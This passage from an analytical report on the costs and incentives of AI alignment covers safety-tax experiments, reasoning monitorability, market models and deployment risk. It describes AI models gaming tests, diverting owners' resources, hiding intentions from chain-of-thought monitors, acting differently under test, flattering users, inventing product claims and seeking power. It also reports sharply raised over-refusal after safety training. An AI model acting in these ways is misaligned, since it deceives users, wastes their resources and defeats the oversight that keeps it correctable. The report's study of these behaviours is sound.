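| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

At 0 degrees, the formula reduces to *S* = *C*, so a more capable model is also safer. At 180 degrees, it reduces to *S* = −*C*, so each gain in capability makes the model less safe. The tax rate is 1 in both cases because squaring removes the sign. Young writes that near 0 degrees, each gain in safety takes away almost as much capability, which contradicts the formula. Elsewhere Young allows for a negative tax when capability and safety improve together, so the theory can distinguish the two cases even though the tax rate can't. The rate measures how closely safety and capability are related, but a developer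 who wants to know whether alignment will reduce capability also needs to know whether the two rise together or trade off.

In Young's theoretical model, part of the alignment tax shrinks as AI models grow, unless the number of capabilities grows as fast. An AI model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap by accident, which adds to the tax. With 100 unrelated capabilities, the overlap would add about 0.024 to the tax rate in a system with 4,096 dimensions, and half as much in one with 8,192.

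Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves. Persuading and manipulating a reader both require understanding what the reader believes, and useful and dangerous compounds share some of the same chemistry. Making the model larger wouldn't remove these overlaps. Young suggests measuring the rate for a given task in models of increasing size to see whether it keeps falling or levels off.

So far this is theory. Young notes similarities with earlier experiments but does not count them as evidence, because many other theories would fit the same results. The theory also covers only small changes to a model, and only the model's average behaviour, which may differ from its behaviour when somebody is trying to break it.

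### What safety training has cost in experiments

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of the alignment tax to Amanda Askell and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but Leike says OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data into the later training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a broader study by Lin and colleagues, which found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after training on human feedback. Of the remedies they tried, merging models worked best, though a slight loss remained.

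Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, in five passes through the set. One version of the experiment used short, formulaic refusals, and the other included long reasoning before each refusal. The study then measured the model's accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

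| Stage of training | Average accuracy, per cent | Harmful answers, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After adding short refusals | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| After adding refusals with long reasoning | 56.31 | 30.80 |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The longer ones lowered accuracy by 7 points and left almost a third of the answers harmful. If value fell in proportion to accuracy, the share *t* of value lost to alignment would be 0.49 with the short refusals and 0.11 with the longer ones, both above the 10 per cent that worried Leike.

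Results for two other models varied. With the longer refusals, one based on DeepSeek's work lost only 1 point on the science test, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. Another, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the computing bill was very small, but it did not include the loss in performance.

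Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety when safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiment is too limited to show that. They used a simple form of training and didn't mix in general data, which had already helped with InstructGPT. Their measure of harm also includes fairly trivial cases, such as a request for a Spanish swear word. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. Safety training may have weakened their reasoning somewhat, but a model can evidently be both safe and good at reasoning.

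More careful methods lose much less capability. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) record how a model's layers respond to general tasks, then remove from each safety-training update whatever would alter those responses. In Young's terms, they use only the part of the safety direction that lies outside the capability subspace. They report almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. Young puts the loss at under 1 per cent on most of them, but not on mathematics and coding. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a similar technique.

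Niu and colleagues worked with models of 7 and 8 billion weights that were already fairly safe. Before the experiments began, one model complied with only 1.36 per cent of the harmful requests in one test, though it did much worse on another. The result suggests that a developer can make a fairly safe model safer cheaply, but it doesn't show what the first round of safety training cost.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *SAVeR²* and claim to have effectively eliminated the tax in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. At each step, they calculate one change to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. They leave the safety change alone if the two point partly the same way, and remove the conflicting part if they conflict. Their method therefore uses the sign that Young's tax rate discards. They also train the model on safety and reasoning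 together, while another AI model scores its reasoning and answers for safety.

The claim is stronger than the results. Average scores on general tests rose slightly for the models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion weights but fell from 65.50 to 64.82 for the one with 7 billion, which lost 6 points on one coding test. The score of the largest model, trained on 1,024 processors, fell from 86.63 to 85.29 on a test of general knowledge. The proof rules out conflict only to a first approximation, so small losses can still accumulate.

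Safety training does more harm to how the models handle harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original 7-billion-weight model wrongly refused 4.67 per cent of these. After safety training it refused 47.67 per cent, and extra training on harmless examples reduced this only to 22.33 per cent. The headline results for that model seem to come from the version without the extra training, since the safety scores are identical. The test questions were chosen to provoke mistakes, so ordinary customers would meet far fewer refusals. But a security tester, whose legitimate work often looks suspicious, might find the model much less useful, and its mathematics scores wouldn't show this.

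Judging by these experiments, a skilled developer can probably keep the drop in mathematics and coding test scores to a few points. It is harder to tell whether the leading companies do as well, because they don't normally sell the same model with and without its safety training.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Refusals deal with harmful requests. To catch a model that misbehaves without being asked to, developers can read the reasoning it writes before acting, or have another AI read it. This chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the model does its important reasoning in words that people can understand.

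Keeping a model's reasoning monitorable may require a developer to give up a better design. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that writing reasoning out in language is a bottleneck, and that a model that reasoned in its internal numbers could be more efficient and more capable. They report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" by the company's account, and that it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. According to press reports, its design lets it reason more without words, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. Google DeepMind also finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though it says the reasoning is still legible.

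Davies and Bearman do not estimate how much performance a developer would sacrifice by keeping the reasoning readable, and other work gives only hints. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes separating a model's abilities into compartments, and says that similar approaches have had drawbacks equivalent to only a few percentage points in cost. But it also says that the design might need more weights to match other models, and extra work to label the training data.

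*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between how well models performed and how easy they were to monitor. One small model trained only to follow instructions became highly monitorable but performed substantially worse. These results suggest that how much performance a developer gives up depends heavily on how it makes a model monitorable. They provide little evidence about what OpenAI would have given up by designing Astra differently.

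Most leading developers appear to value readable reasoning, but Davies and Bearman think each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without some assurance that its competitors will too. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become less readable and released the model anyway, despite the criticism that followed. It apparently valued what it gained from the design more than the readability it lost.

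### What developers spend on safety

Public information about safety spending is very poor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, such as how they test for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. None measures the share of a company's money, staff or computing that goes to safety. The closest indicators cover technical safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic's C+, the highest grade, is therefore not a measure of how much it spends on safety. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. This finding isn't a headcount, but it suggests that the company spends little on safety.

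Leike's rough guess of 5 to 20 per cent is one of the few estimates available, and it covers a single model from 2022. Much of that money also made the model more useful to customers, so it may not all count as safety spending.

Any published share would also depend on what the developer counts as safety spending. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model, including $15 million on human feedback, $3 million on testing for dangerous behaviour and $1 million on research into hidden misalignment. Its safety spending is 19 per cent of the total if all three count and 1 per cent if only the research does. It would also have to decide whether to include the cost of securing the weights. A company might choose the broad definition to look responsible or to support a complaint to a regulator about the burden of safety.

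Even a well-defined figure for alignment spending would be hard to interpret. A developer may spend little because alignment is cheap or because it is neglecting the problem, and a high figure may include work that customers were happy to pay for. Outsiders can measure some of the performance tax by testing models, but they mostly have to guess at *a*.

### Whether refusal training tells us about hidden misalignment

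The refusal experiments measured the cost of adding safeguards. Developers know which requests they want the model to refuse, so they can write training examples and count the mistakes. With hidden misalignment, they don't know which behaviour to correct, or whether any needs correcting.

The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place illustrates the difference. Its developers could have moved the coin around during training at almost no cost, and the performance tax would have been negative because the agent would have collected more coins. The hard part was realising that the agent had learned the wrong thing. For a system that does thousands of kinds of work, finding such mistakes could take far more time and money than correcting them.

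Preventing hidden misalignment may therefore reduce performance less than refusal training does, because a system that reliably pursues the right goal doesn't need to turn away legitimate work. But it may require much more testing and monitoring and cause longer delays, which the refusal experiments hardly measure. Young's theory doesn't supply these measurements, since it takes the safety direction as given. If a developer has chosen the wrong direction, the tax rate will correctly describe the tradeoff for that direction rather than for the one the developer wanted.

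*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, also cautions against assuming that alignment must make a model less useful, and notes that studies of the alignment tax measure different things. In some models, researchers have traced refusals to a few small components, but this doesn't show that safety as a whole is a separate part that a developer can add or remove. A cheap way of adding refusals might leave the model's other aims unchanged.

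Some methods try to change a model's tendencies more broadly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial texts to the data a model first learns from, and reports improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general abilities. The method also fits into existing training without new algorithms, which should make developers more willing to use it. This is encouraging evidence that alignment work beyond refusals can place little burden on developers. It is much harder to establish whether the method prevents hidden misalignment in a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

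A developer who picks methods by their measured alignment tax could also pick one that makes matters worse. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising a model for particular content in its written reasoning can teach it to hide bad intentions while still behaving the same way. The model's test scores might barely change and its reasoning would look cleaner, so the method would seem to work and to have a low tax, but the developer would have lost one of the better ways to discover the problem.

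AI systems might eventually do much of the search. Leike argues that a large performance tax would matter less for this work, because a system doing alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers. Suppose the research needed computing worth 1 per cent of the cost of developing a new model. A tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that to 11 per cent, which a developer might well accept. But this calculation holds only if the tax doesn't grow much from one generation of models to the next. The developer would also still have to wait for the research to finish before releasing the model.

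## Whether customers and prices punish misaligned AI

A developer that invests in alignment may recover some of the expense through sales. An AI system that ignores instructions, or reports work it hasn't done, is a worse product than one that does what its owner asks. If customers can tell the difference, they will pay more for the better system, and developers that skimp on alignment will lose business. On this view, competition for customers will lead developers to make their systems obedient.

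### The product-quality argument

Suppose a company sells a powerful system that favours the company over the customer whenever their interests conflict. Even without goodwill on anyone's part, a competitor can offer a system that does what the customer wants, and customers will buy that one instead. If so, having at least one good system on the market may matter more than keeping every bad one off it.

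Korinek and Balwit accept that this argument applies to direct alignment, meaning alignment with the operator's goals, and InstructGPT showed that alignment can make a product more attractive. Big customers also have the resources to inspect what they buy closely.

Two economic models from late 2026 partly support the argument. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies companies that build a provider's AI model into their own products, and concludes that these "downstream firms are interested in safer models because they incur safety-related costs". Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, suggests that if some AI models misuse their owners' computing more than others, the ability to switch "could provide another source of discipline alongside market prices". Both papers also describe ways discipline can fall short even when buyers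 know exactly what they are getting.

### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Tsoy's model, published in October, has one provider and several competing firms that use its AI. The firms might be travel agencies with a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The chatbot reduces the agencies' costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the firms move in this order:

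1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and consumers' demand determines the prices.

Everyone knows the results of the earlier steps. Only the firms lose reputation or pay fines after accidents, because Tsoy assumes that it is hard to hold a provider responsible for models that other firms adapt and deploy. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, since the firms will pay more for a safer model, which saves them money.

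Safety training uses examples to teach the model to avoid accidents, and each new example helps less than the last. A firm's own examples help it more than the provider's do, because they come from its line of work. In a simple version of Tsoy's formula, if the provider uses *n* examples and a firm adds *k*, accidents cost the firm *c* / (*k* + √*n*) on each unit it sells. Ten thousand of the provider's examples then help a travel agency as much as a hundred of its own, but they also help every other agency.

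Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more trips, but some of its new customers come from other agencies and are no gain to the industry. Under the formula above, two firms selling almost identical products would each have about 41 per cent more safety training, counting the provider's examples at their reduced value, than if they had agreed to maximise their joint profits.

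But more competition doesn't always make products safer, because it also reduces each firm's sales, and a firm that sells less saves less by preventing accidents. The same two firms would use about 6 per cent more training if their products didn't compete at all. If the products are halfway between unrelated and identical, going from two firms to ten cuts the training behind each product by a third, unless the provider makes up the difference.

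The provider may invest too little because it pays for safety training before the firms have agreed to a fee, and then shares the benefit with them. Under the same formula, if it gets half the gain from each deal and charges a fixed subscription, and the firms still do some training of their own, it would use only a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's profits. The firms would be better off if they all paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone. The shortfall is worse when the provider charges by the amount of text the model processes, because each firm's costs then rise with its sales. A firm with higher costs loses business to its rivals, so it agrees to pay less overall.

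In an informal extension with several providers, Tsoy finds that competition lowers providers' fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety. A competing offer reduces what a firm will pay by a fixed sum, however much safety training the provider has done, so the reward for doing a little more stays the same. But in the simplest version of the extension, firms and providers are paired at random, so a provider cannot attract more customers by being safer. The extension therefore leaves largely untested the product-quality argument that providers would compete on safety.

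### Minimum standards and the limits of the model

A regulator could require a minimum level of safety in the firms' finished products. If the minimum is below what the firms already provide, nothing changes. If it is higher, the firms do more training, and the provider does at least as much as before. The regulator could instead set a minimum for the provider's model. The firms may then do less training, but the total amount of training doesn't fall. Tsoy contrasts these results with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had a single downstream firm and treated the costs of safety differently. In that model, weak safety rules could backfire.

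Requiring the provider to make a moderate minimum investment in safety can raise the industry's profits, because the provider would otherwise invest too little. Very strict rules reduce profits and may lead firms to stop using the AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes that auditors can measure safety and that the regulator enforces the rules perfectly. Larger fines for accidents would also increase investment, but dividing the existing liability between the firms and the provider would not, because the provider would recover its share through higher fees.

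Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Counting that harm, as an appendix does, doesn't always justify more safety training. Safer products cost less to make, so firms sell more of them, and some accidents will happen however well firms train the model. If those accidents are serious enough, the extra sales can do more harm than the training prevents.

Tsoy's most important restriction is the exclusion of catastrophic risk. The model covers fairly minor errors that become rarer in a predictable way as developers add training data. Firms see enough of these accidents to know what they cost, and can pay for them out of revenue. The formula doesn't cover a disaster that would bankrupt the firm, or a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. The finding that competition encourages investment in safety is therefore little evidence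 about either case.

### An agent with two aims

The accidents in Tsoy's model are mistakes. In November, Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, published a model of an AI agent that has its own aim. Firms give the agent computing capacity for useful work, and it diverts some to a task its owner hasn't authorised. For example, a software agent might concentrate on passing performance tests without writing the software its owner needs. The owner knows what the agent is like but can't directly control how it uses the capacity.

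The agent has *A* units of capacity and diverts *b* of them. It chooses *b* to maximise

*J* = *m*Π(*A* − *b*) + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on how much capacity remains for useful work. People can expect to keep a share *m* of it after economy-wide losses. The second term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The proxy weight ψ determines how strongly the agent values the score, and the scale *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion becomes less valuable to the agent.

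The agent stops diverting capacity when one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it would add to the score. If Π′ is the marginal profit, meaning the profit from one more unit of useful capacity, this gives the first-order condition

*m*Π′ = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*).

Suppose ψ and *b*₀ are both 1. If people keep all their income and marginal profit is 0.5, the condition is 0.5 = 1 / (1 + *b*), so the agent diverts 1 unit.

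| | Share of income retained, *m* | Marginal profit | Units diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After shared risk rises | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| If marginal profit then rises | 0.8 | 0.625 | 1 |

Marginal profit can rise through what Pinter calls price discipline. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI becomes more profitable, both because it is scarcer and because labour is cheaper, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

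In the full model, price discipline cannot bring diversion back to 1, because marginal profit stays high only while useful capacity is scarce. Suppose each firm has 4 units of capacity, and that 1 per cent more useful capacity adds 0.2 per cent to output, as in one of Pinter's examples. When *m* falls to 0.8, marginal profit rises to about 0.54 and diversion settles at about 1.3. Scarcity and cheaper labour have reversed about two fifths of the increase in diversion. Owners and employees are still worse off than before, because output, dividends and wages have all fallen.

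In Pinter's model, prices restrain the agent only because it places some value on its owner's profit. An agent that placed no value on profit would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. This differs from customers punishing a bad product, because no firm in the model can switch to a better agent or produce anything without AI.

### How shared risk weakens price discipline

In Pinter's model, diversion also raises the chance of a common loss, which destroys part of the whole economy's output. One firm's agents might damage another firm's systems, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A common loss reduces firms' income but not the agent's score, because the agent has already passed its tests. When other agents divert more, an agent can expect less from useful work, so it diverts more too.

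Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. In an example where a common loss destroys 99 per cent of income, the same economy has three equilibria, states that persist if the agents expect them. Pinter gives the diversion in each, and the other figures follow from the model's formulas.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
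| Share of income people can expect to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |

The agents are equally misaligned in all three columns, with a proxy weight of 0.023. The middle state is unstable because a small error in the agents' expectations tends to grow. If the weight were at most 0.020, an economy with no diversion would be possible, since an agent would lose more than it gained by diverting its first unit. Above about 0.027, only the state with high diversion remains. Raising the weight by less than a fifth could thus take the economy from a small amount of diversion to the loss of most of its useful capacity.

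Who runs the agents also matters. If one provider directed the agents of many firms, it would consider that diversion anywhere raises the risk to all its clients, which would encourage useful work. But it would also consider that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which makes diversion less costly. Pinter finds that either effect can be larger.

### Too much AI in one sector, too little in another

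Pinter finds that firms in a one-sector economy may install too much AI capacity. Each firm considers what another unit of capacity would earn at current wages and risk. But when every firm expands, wages rise, which weakens price discipline, and the agents divert some of the new capacity. This makes a common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion. In one illustration, the firms install 1 unit of capacity when the best amount is about 0.86.

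This result can reverse with two sectors. Suppose consumers want software and electronic devices together, and the software agents divert much more capacity than the device agents. If device makers install more AI, software becomes scarce relative to devices and its price rises. Useful work in software then becomes more profitable, so the software agents divert less. In Pinter's main example, the agents divert about 61 per cent of capacity in one sector and 0.25 per cent in the other. Expanding the second sector slightly reduces total diversion and makes people better off, even though some of the new capacity is diverted.

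Pinter tested 27 settings of the agents' proxy weights, and a small expansion of the second sector was beneficial in 25. Total diversion fell in only 14 of those 25, and in the other 11 the gain in production outweighed the greater risk. The result depends on consumers needing both products. If they can easily replace software with devices, firms' higher wage costs outweigh any rise in the price of software, and adding capacity no longer reduces total diversion.

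To correct these choices, a government could charge firms for each unit of AI capacity they install and return the money to households. In the main example, a small charge on the sector with high diversion makes people better off, while a charge on the other sector makes them worse off. Charging both sectors the same small amount was beneficial in all 27 cases. A uniform charge therefore looks safer than a targeted one, but the model is so simplified that, according to Pinter, setting actual rates would require precise data.

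### Checking the agents

Owners can also pay to verify an agent's work. In the software example, they might use hidden tests, which make it harder for the agent to earn credit for code that only appears to work. Verification reduces the proxy weight, so the agent diverts less.

Whether owners buy too little verification is less clear. A firm that checks its agent more thoroughly gets more useful work at the current wage. But if every firm does so, they all want more employees and wages rise, which makes useful AI less profitable and partly offsets the improvement. Owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk, but when there is, verification also protects other firms, so they could buy too much or too little.

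Pinter recommends that all firms spend a little less on AI capacity and a little more on verification. Better control would make up for the lost capacity, so useful output would stay about the same. The agents would divert less, the risk of a common loss would fall, and people would be better off. No single firm has enough reason to do this, because most of the reduction in risk benefits others.

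To estimate how much diversion to expect in practice, Pinter asked four large language models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year. Each estimated how much capacity the agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be, and how much income would survive it. With their central estimates, the economic model has a single equilibrium in which agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the annual probability of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent.

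These figures are weak evidence that markets keep diversion low. The language models had already estimated diversion at 1 to 6.5 per cent without common risk, and Pinter acknowledges that low diversion is largely an input to the exercise. Adding common risk raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. Some of the same assessments included much worse scenarios, with the probability of a common loss at about 68 and 83 per cent in two of them. The estimates also come from AI systems, which may not be reliable judges of how often AI systems misuse their owners' resources.

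### Training a model to win customers

In both economic models, somebody values the useful work that a misaligned system fails to do. In many real markets, however, the seller earns money when a customer approves of something, even if that approval is mistaken. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how training for approval changes an AI model.

El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, played by an OpenAI model, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

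The researchers compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. If the two performed equally well, each would win half the comparisons. Another OpenAI model checked the texts for false or harmful content by comparing them with the source material. The table shows results for text feedback.

| | Share of contests won by the trained model | Texts with false claims, before training | After training |
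|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular. Training also increased populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts.

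El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches Llama wrote before and after training. The trained model won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, which is very close to its result with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness was real, at least for sales.

The figures in the abstract make the connection between winning and lying look neater than it was. The abstract pairs a "6.3% increase in sales" with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure means that a model won 56.3 per cent of contests instead of 50, not that sales grew by 6.3 per cent. It also comes from the simpler training method, under which deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent. The 14 per cent rise comes from training with text feedback. The abstract's election figures combine results from two models.

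The increase in false claims also explains little of the models' success. Misrepresentation rose by about 0.3 percentage points among Llama's sales pitches. Even if every additional false pitch turned an even contest into a certain win, this would account for less than 0.2 points of a gain of almost 6. Qwen's pitches became less honest but hardly sold better. The audience seems to have mostly rewarded other things, such as livelier writing, and some false claims appeared alongside them.

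But the audience did nothing to stop the false claims, because it saw only the pitches and couldn't check them. A real customer who expected silicone and received plastic could return the case and leave a bad review. If the experiment had continued through several rounds of purchases and complaints, training might have favoured honesty. Repeated rounds would help less with campaign statements or news posts, since few readers check them against the facts.

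### Flattery as a selling point

Users rewarded a fault more directly in a well-known product failure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

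OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI relied on their approval when it launched the update.

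OpenAI began to withdraw the model three days later, after users had posted examples and complained. Supporters of the product-quality argument can fairly cite this quick correction. ChatGPT's users had plenty of examples to compare, and the flattery was so crude that many found it ridiculous. A developer that kept such a model would probably have annoyed many customers.

Still, customers' first reactions had helped make the system sycophantic. People may enjoy praise in a single answer but dislike a system that praises everything, so ratings of single answers mislead the developer. Milder sycophancy might please users for months without producing any embarrassing examples. A person who asks whether to leave a job and is told the plan is brilliant may never find out what advice they would have got from a more candid system.

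### Which faults buyers can see

Customers notice at once when a system refuses ordinary requests, writes code that doesn't run or takes too long to answer. Competition should push developers to fix these faults quickly, but it may also push them to remove refusals that protect other people. Customers can also discover that a system exaggerates its success if they eventually see the results. If code passes its tests but fails six months later, a company may work out what went wrong, but by then switching suppliers may be expensive.

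Rare faults are much harder to see, even when they're serious enough to make a system a bad purchase. Suppose a system saves a customer $10 on each task, but once in every 10,000 tasks it does something that costs him $200,000. The failures cost an average of $20 a task, so he loses an average of $10 a task by using it. If he tries the system on 1,000 tasks before buying, there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing will go wrong, in which case he will conclude that it saves money. A developer with millions of users could measure the failure rate, but would then have to decide whether to disclose it to them.

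Some faults, like the coin-collecting agent's, do not show up however long the trial lasts. A misaligned system could also have a perfect record because it has few permissions and so no opportunity to misbehave. Its customers would be satisfied for the same reasons as an aligned system's customers. Buyers are also unlikely to notice what their own system adds to a shared risk like the one in Pinter's model, because they cannot see it from their own experience alone.

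When buyers cannot see a fault, sellers have trouble charging more for a product without it. Suppose customers would pay $20 more for a system without hidden misalignment, and removing the misalignment costs the developer $12. If customers could recognise the better system, the developer would gain $8 by making it. If they cannot, both systems sell for the same price, and a developer who doesn't spend the $12 makes more money. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars whose defects only the seller knows about.

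Inspections and warranties partly solve the problem of hidden defects in used cars, and AI developers could offer both. A warranty works if the customer can prove that the system caused the damage and the developer can afford to pay. An independent inspector can run far more tests than most customers, and may also examine the system's internal workings or its written reasoning. But inspectors who can observe only behaviour may certify a system that deceived customers if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

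## Why a developer may deploy a system it believes is dangerous

An inspector's certificate can mislead a developer as easily as a customer, but a developer may also deploy a system that it believes might one day help to destroy humanity. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who wrote the page with the coal-mining example, argued in 2022 that a person can sincerely want humanity to survive and still gain enough from a dangerous system to use it, even though they would be destroyed along with everyone else if the worst happened.

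### What one person's restraint is worth

In one of Grace's examples, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. He believes that such AI systems have bad motives and that people are gradually disempowering humanity by giving them money and work, and he cares about this. But hiring one AI lawyer would add very little to the problem, and he isn't willing to pay an extra $9,900 to avoid that.

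Suppose 100 million people face this choice, and each one who hires the AI lawyer adds a hundred-millionth to the probability that humanity loses control. Someone acting alone would refuse only if preventing that outcome were worth more than $990 billion to him. If all 100 million agreed to refuse, each would give up the same $9,900, but together they would prevent the loss of control, so the agreement would benefit anyone to whom preventing it was worth more than $9,900. Without an agreement, they may all hire the AI lawyer even though they understand the danger.

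Grace's other example is closer to a developer's position. The head of a project can deploy the largest model yet or call it off. He believes models become a threat to humanity at some size he doesn't know, and he gives this one a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. He values the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as his career, which would suffer badly if he stopped.

His choice depends on four quantities. Let *F* be the value he places on humanity's future, *C* what he gives up by stopping, *p* the chance that deploying the model leads to catastrophe, and *q* the chance that stopping would prevent that catastrophe. Stopping gains him *pqF* on average and costs him *C*, so it pays only when

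*F* / *C* > 1 / (*pq*).

| Chance of catastrophe, *p* | Chance that stopping prevents it, *q* | Stopping pays if the future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100 times what he gives up |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 times |
| 10% | 100% | 10 times |
| 10% | 10% | 100 times |

At a risk of 1 per cent, a developer would deploy even if he valued the future 99 times as much as his career. That threshold rises to 1,000 times if he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will soon cause the same catastrophe anyway. Grace points out that if many people reason like this, even those who would never have deployed the system if the decision were theirs alone have a reason to do so. Estimates of *q* are hard to check, and a developer who wants to go ahead has a motive to choose a low one.

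The harm may also be decades away. If the project head discounts future losses by 3 per cent a year, a catastrophe in 30 years counts for about 41 per cent as much as one today, which raises the first threshold in the table from 100 to 243. *C* can also include losses to other people. Someone who expects the model to cure diseases will think that stopping sacrifices far more than a career.

Grace's argument shows that a developer can still have an incentive to deploy a system it knows is dangerous, but not that this is usually the case. A person who valued the future a million times as much as his career would stop in every row of the table, and so would many ordinary people if they thought the risk was 50 per cent and that stopping would work.

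### Systems that look good enough to deploy

Most developers probably won't have a figure as clear as 1 per cent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined how a system that would seek power over people might come into use when those deploying it are unsure or mistaken about it. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or political strategy, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. He divided the argument that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

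| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but are "superficially attractive to deploy" | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
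| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10. He describes the figures as unstable, and using low or high values in the table gave him estimates from about 1 to 40 per cent. Only the second, third and fourth premises depend on what developers have reason to do. On his original figures, if the systems can be built, there is a 21 per cent chance that developers build and deploy some that do a trillion dollars of damage.

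The second premise can hold even if nobody wants a system that seeks power. Carlsmith compares the incentive to one for making flammable tables. If people will buy tables, and the most efficient tables to make are flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable ones, even though customers would prefer tables that don't burn.

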